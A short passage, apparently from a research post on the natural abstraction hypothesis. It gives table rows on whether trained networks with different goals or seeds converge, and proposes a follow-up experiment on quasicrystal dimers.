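| Scores drop when the goal differs | This counts heavily against Wentworth's version, since both goals need the same two variables |
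| Pairs that differ only in their seed score poorly | Convergence fails for these networks even when they share everything else |

Because the gas is the standard example of a natural abstraction, a failure here would be more informative than a success. If the experiment succeeded, the researchers could repeat it on a system whose natural latents are unfamiliar, such as the dimers on a quasicrystal. They would then be less likely to build the expected answer into the sensors and goals.
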